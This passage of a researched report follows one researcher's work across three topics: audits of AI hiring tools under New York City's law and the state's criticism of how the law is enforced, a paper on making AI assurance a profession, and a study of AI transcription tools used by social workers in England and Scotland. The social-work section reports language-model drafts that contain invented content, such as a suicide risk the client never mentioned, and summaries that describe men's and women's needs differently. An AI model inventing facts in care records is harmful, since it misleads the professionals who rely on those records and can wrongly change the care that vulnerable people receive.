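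In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier figure of nine in 386, which counts ratios rather than audits. One audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The newer figure weakens the idea that employers published only flattering results. Many published a ratio that a lawyer could use against them, though no one knows how many worse ratios employers kept private.

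Gerchick and colleagues also measured the damage from the missing data that auditors had described. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The earlier example had 200 women, 60 of whom were selected. If it also had 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 60 ÷ 250, or 24%. If all 50 were women the tool selected, the rate would be 110 ÷ 250, or 44%. With the men's rate fixed at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1.

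On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that it is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminate, but both make it hard to be reassured by a published ratio of 0.9.

The rules themselves caused other problems. Employers may pool data with other users of the same tool, so a reader often cannot tell whether a report reflects the hiring of the company that posted it. An audit by ConductorAI for the broadcaster NBC, which *Code & conduct* reproduces, covers more than four million applicants, probably from many companies. Auditors may use test data when real data are too scarce, and some generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. For tools that score applicants, the audit compares groups at the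 median, which is a problem because an employer may interview only the top tenth.

### The state's review of enforcement

Interviewees had doubted that the city department could enforce the law. The department relied on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to file if they don't know that software rejected them. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

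In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

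*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells audits under the law and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. It also corrects *Null Compliance*, which states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller found that the department could do so but rarely did.

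The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because so little can be learned from a missing audit. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, monitor the annual audits and make more use of the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up procedures for finding unreported violations. The second refusal leaves the main gap open, because an employer that wrongly exempts itself and tells applicants nothing is unlikely to attract a complaint.

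WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement. It attributes this to more money and staff, and to Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The alert describes enforcement in general, and is not evidence that employers now face fines for missing bias audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

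## The assurance profession and AI note-taking in social work, 2025–2026

The people Groves interviewed about New York's law disagreed about who counted as an auditor. In her next project she asked what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession, with entry requirements and codes of conduct like those of medicine or accountancy. She worked with Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties non-profit in Washington. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they held 15 semi-structured interviews with people from audit firms, model-testing organisations, standards bodies and providers of training or certification. They published the results in *Going pro?*, a discussion paper for policymakers and practitioners (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025).

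### What a profession would need

The paper describes professionalisation as a mixture of training, shared practices, codes of conduct, membership bodies and regular checks on competence. *Certification* recognises a person's competence, usually after training and an exam, while *accreditation* recognises that an organisation is fit to do assessments. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, for example, accredits medical laboratories.

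Interviewees agreed that assurance should test claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that it requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but they agreed on little else. Several with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a formal process with regulatory consequences, while others found the word useful with clients. Most thought that no one person could master all the subjects and preferred mixed teams, which smaller firms may struggle to afford. The skills also become outdated quickly. One practitioner said that methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

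Common standards had the widest support, though interviewees disliked many of the existing ones. They often criticised ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, because a company can meet some of its criteria just by having a process, even a weak one. One auditor said a company could comply with very little work or an enormous amount, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". Some interviewees would accept a weak standard to help the field progress, while others feared it would reduce assurance to paperwork.

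Nearly all participants wanted certification or accreditation, and many suggested their own organisation was best placed to provide it. The named participants include the heads of ForHumanity and Babl AI, which both train and certify AI auditors. Groves and colleagues acknowledge these interests and call their evidence partial. They also report doubts about certificates. Clients may be unable to tell a demanding certificate from a worthless one, and experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, so having a certificate could come to suggest inexperience. More dangerously, someone with a general certificate might approve a medical system without understanding medicine.

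The paper makes seven recommendations:

1. Practitioners and their organisations should establish which skills all assurance work requires and which belong to particular fields, such as finance or social media.
2. Certification should come in modular tracks, for instance in technical testing, risk management or law.
3. Governments should include AI assurance in national skills programmes and help pay for training.
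4. Standards bodies should write both general standards and specific ones for particular systems and uses. They could try out a red-teaming standard on a mental health chatbot, for example.
5. The profession should serve the organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, with grants for small firms and assurance requirements in purchasing.
6. Standards, certification and training should show clients how assurance helps their business as well as accountability.
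7. The field should develop an ethical culture, through codes of conduct and regular gatherings.

### Can paying clients make assurance rigorous?

The sixth recommendation responds to the politics of 2025, when a British AI bill was in doubt and US congressional leaders had tried and failed to stop states from making AI policy for ten years. Groves and colleagues reason that if fewer laws require assurance, companies will need another motive to buy it. That motive may come from customers who distrust AI, corporate buyers who fear liability, and investors and insurers who want reliable information. Safety can also align with commercial interests, since a model that misses signs of cancer in older women is both dangerous and a bad product. An assurer who begins by asking whether the product works can build a relationship with the client and raise wider risks later.

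Their main historical example is the three-point seatbelt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959. Volvo ran crash tests and waived its patent rights, other manufacturers adopted the belt, and legislation followed. The example shows that a company can profit from safety, but it is only loosely comparable to outside assurance because Volvo was testing its own design. British drivers also did not have to wear a belt until 1983. The paper gives a counter-example from the same industry. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and a regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency, exposed this in 2015.

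Clients can make assurance rigorous if they stand to lose from a bad assessment. A hospital that pays for a test of a scanning tool before buying it wants to hear about faults. A developer that pays for a test of its own tool would rather the tool passed, which gives the assurer the same reason to be lenient that New York's auditors had. The paper's glossary calls an assurer third-party only if it has no contract with the company under review. Assurance that developers buy for their own tools is therefore second-party, although the paper attributes the quality of independent assessments to their lower risk of conflicts of interest.

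Even a careful buyer may overlook harm to other people. An employer wants a hiring tool that finds good staff cheaply, and may lose little if the tool wrongly rejects some older applicants, who are not paying for the audit. Groves and colleagues want assurers to balance such risks against the client's priorities, but admit that commercial pressure may erode professional ethics and that formal accountability is needed to support them. The market argument therefore relies on enforcement too.

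The interviews also suggest that much of the commercial demand comes indirectly from regulation. One interviewee expected large companies to want assurance even where it was not required, because they feared exclusion from markets under the EU's AI Act and fines from financial regulators. Two thought the market was better developed in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Britain has more than 500 companies selling AI assurance, about 80 of them specialists, yet demand for third-party work has lagged behind supply. Regulation can also distort the market. One interviewee complained that the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act were so onerous that the work had gone to the four biggest accounting firms. On this evidence, clients will probably pay for competent tests of whether a product works, but tests for harm to outsiders need a law or a buyer with a public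 duty, such as the NHS.

The British government chose a largely voluntary approach. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which planned a consortium of stakeholders to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the AI assurance profession. Clients would still be free to hire an assurer who ignored a voluntary code. The code and framework resemble proposals in *Going pro?*, but this is weak evidence that the paper influenced the roadmap, because a government blog had discussed certification for the profession as early as July 2023.

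In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

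### AI note-taking in social work

Most organisations that use AI have no outside auditor, and their staff have to catch its mistakes. Groves's next project studied one such group, social workers whose councils had given them AI transcription tools. These tools record a conversation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft a case note, an assessment or a care plan. The social worker is supposed to correct the draft before pasting it into the council's records. Errors can enter when the software mistranscribes a word or when the language model's summary includes something nobody said.

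Councils adopted the tools quickly because social workers are scarce and spend much of their time on records. By early 2025, 85 local authorities were already using one product, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *Transcribing trust*, quotes a claim by Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, that AI tools could almost halve the time social workers spent on paperwork. The project aimed to learn why councils were buying the tools, how social workers used them and how to evaluate them better.

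The institute published the findings as *Scribe and prejudice?* on 12 February 2026. Groves wrote it with Oliver Bruff, a researcher in the institute's social and economic policy team. They drew on 39 interviews and 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, and sorted the transcripts into themes. Bruff said on the day of publication that most interviewees were social workers and the rest were senior council managers and experts from industry and universities. He was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar for CELCIS, a Scottish children's care organisation. Some press reports instead describe all 39 interviewees as social workers.

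### Time saved

Almost all the social workers reported benefits. Some had halved the time they spent on documents and saved several hours a week, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. One could see four times as many people in a month, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, and another no longer turned on a laptop at weekends. Several found it easier to pay attention to a family when they did not have to type. Neurodivergent staff could find the tools especially helpful.

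Differences in how people used the tools partly explain the range. Some recorded whole conversations and had the software summarise them, some recorded but wrote their own reports, and others only dictated notes afterwards, according to a summary of the findings by CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Many preferred to use the tools in meetings with other professionals. A child who has been through a police interview may not want another recording device in the room, and social workers said they would avoid recording people with paranoia or schizophrenia.

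Social workers could also lose the time they saved. Most still chose how to use it, but one team leader thought that councils might later respond with bigger caseloads or quicker appointments. One manager wanted to test whether the tools would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one.

### Errors and the people who check for them

In the most serious error described in the interviews, a draft case note referred to suicidal ideation that the client had never mentioned. The social worker deleted the reference before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained gibberish, misspelt names or the wrong people's names. One included the weather and the family's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. Some social workers found the prose formal and academic, and one called the language about children in her care "horrific".

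Everyone agreed that the social worker should check the draft, but they disagreed about how thoroughly. Some read every line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text in. Councils and suppliers rely on this check, but their instructions don't give overworked social workers more time to do it. Newcastle City Council requires a thorough review of each note in its public entry on the tool, and Beam, which makes the widely used Magic Notes, tells customers to treat AI-generated notes as first drafts.

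The public also appears to care about the check. At the CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, presented an experiment in which his team randomly assigned English carers to read one of three versions of a needs assessment. In these versions, a social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. When the check was not mentioned, scores fell sharply on almost every measure of fairness. When it was, the AI version scored better than manual notes on transparency but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers were judging an imaginary assessment and did not know how long the check took.

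### What interviews can show about error rates

The interviews show that the tools invent things and that some errors reach official records. One interviewee had seen wrong names and mention of a cat in a child's file because a colleague had not proofread properly. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because people remember a false report of suicidal thoughts better than a wrong date, and cannot report errors they failed to notice. None of the interviewees thought AI errors were getting through in their own records, but some had seen them in the records of colleagues, who might well have thought their own records were free of them too.

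To measure the error rate, researchers would need a sample of recordings and a careful human transcript of each. They could then count the errors in the AI draft and the final record, grade them by seriousness, and compare both documents with notes that social workers had written without AI. They would need that comparison because tired social workers make mistakes too. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, acknowledges in an article that shares the study's title, *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), that the AI notes may be as good as a stretched social worker's, or better.

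A single accuracy figure would still not be enough, because it doesn't show how serious the errors are. James Arrowsmith, a social care lawyer quoted in Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), suggests that a draft may be at least 95% accurate and that the risk lies in the rest. If one sentence in a 100-sentence note describes an invented suicide risk, 99% of the sentences are accurate, but the note could still change what happens to someone.

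Some errors cannot be detected from a single note. Researchers at the London School of Economics found that AI-generated summaries of care needs used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women (LSE, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*). A social worker who reads a mild but plausible summary of a woman's needs has no matching summary of a man's to compare it with. The researchers did not know which models councils were using, so their result shows a risk but does not measure bias in actual council records.

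### What councils measured

Councils could have collected some of this evidence, but they mostly counted hours saved, assessments completed and visits per worker. Some also asked staff about their wellbeing or the quality of records, and a few with more money involved people with experience of care. The choice of measures is understandable, because managers had bought the tools to relieve a staff shortage and were under pressure to prove a return on the investment. But it left them with little idea whether decisions about people's care had got better or worse.

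Suppliers also take part in the evaluations. Kingston Council worked with Beam on its pilot of Magic Notes, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that research commissioned by Beam found time savings and better contact with clients, but also inaccuracies and assumptions that practitioners sometimes spent a long time correcting. The research is useful evidence, but councils still have no independent comparison of the products' accuracy or bias.

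Dumfries and Galloway Council has been both enthusiastic and cautious about AI note-taking. Stephen Morgan, its director of social work, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot team had saved up to nine hours a week on average. He called the tool "a Dictaphone and a typist" and said that it did not analyse data, but this understates what the software does, since by his own account it also produces a list of actions from a supervision meeting. The council does not use the time saved to increase caseloads, and managers check that records are personal to each child. It trained 1,100 people but left use of the tool optional, and about 300 use it regularly. Studies that interview users, as Groves and Bruff mainly did, will gather much less evidence from the 800 or so who do not use it regularly.

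Councils also disagreed about where the tools should be used. Some banned them from statutory work such as safeguarding, the protection of people at risk of abuse or neglect. Morgan began his pilot in a statutory team, partly because it was short of staff. Some police forces prohibited AI recording in joint meetings and others did not, so a social worker could face different rules from one child protection meeting to the next.

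### Recommendations and replies

Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* sets out the recommendations in *Scribe and prejudice?*. The paper recommends that the government extend its pilots to more places and services and create a What Works Centre for AI in Public Services to gather and share evidence from evaluations. It also recommends that councils specify the outcomes they want when they buy a tool, and that regulators and councils write guidance for statutory processes and formal proceedings, with clear lines of accountability and advice from people who have received care. Bruff asked at the webinar whether social workers should answer for design decisions made in Silicon Valley. At present they could face professional or legal consequences for an error that began in the software.

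The government should also require councils to list their tools in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of algorithms in government. Newcastle already has an entry. A family or a judge can learn from the register that a council uses AI, but not which sentences in a file came from it. Another proposal is to make AI-generated care records identifiable, perhaps with watermarks. That would help more with tracing the text, but a mark on a whole record would not separate the model's words from the social worker's corrections.

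Groves agreed that policymakers should look at how technology can help public sector workers, but warned that saving time "is not necessarily the same thing as delivering public benefit", especially if it reduces accuracy or accountability.

Arrowsmith was more worried by reports that social workers let AI complete parts of care plans, because the tool might then shape the decision as well as record the evidence. He cited Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, who said that writing notes gives a social worker time to reflect on a case. Arrowsmith added that an exhausted person typing in the evening is unlikely to reflect much. CASCAIDr accepted the warnings and proposed adding its own legal materials to the tools, an idea in which it has an obvious interest. It conceded that this would not help if the transcription was poor.

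In September 2026 Aspen Digital still listed Groves as a Senior Researcher at the institute and a member of the AI for Food Security Working Group.
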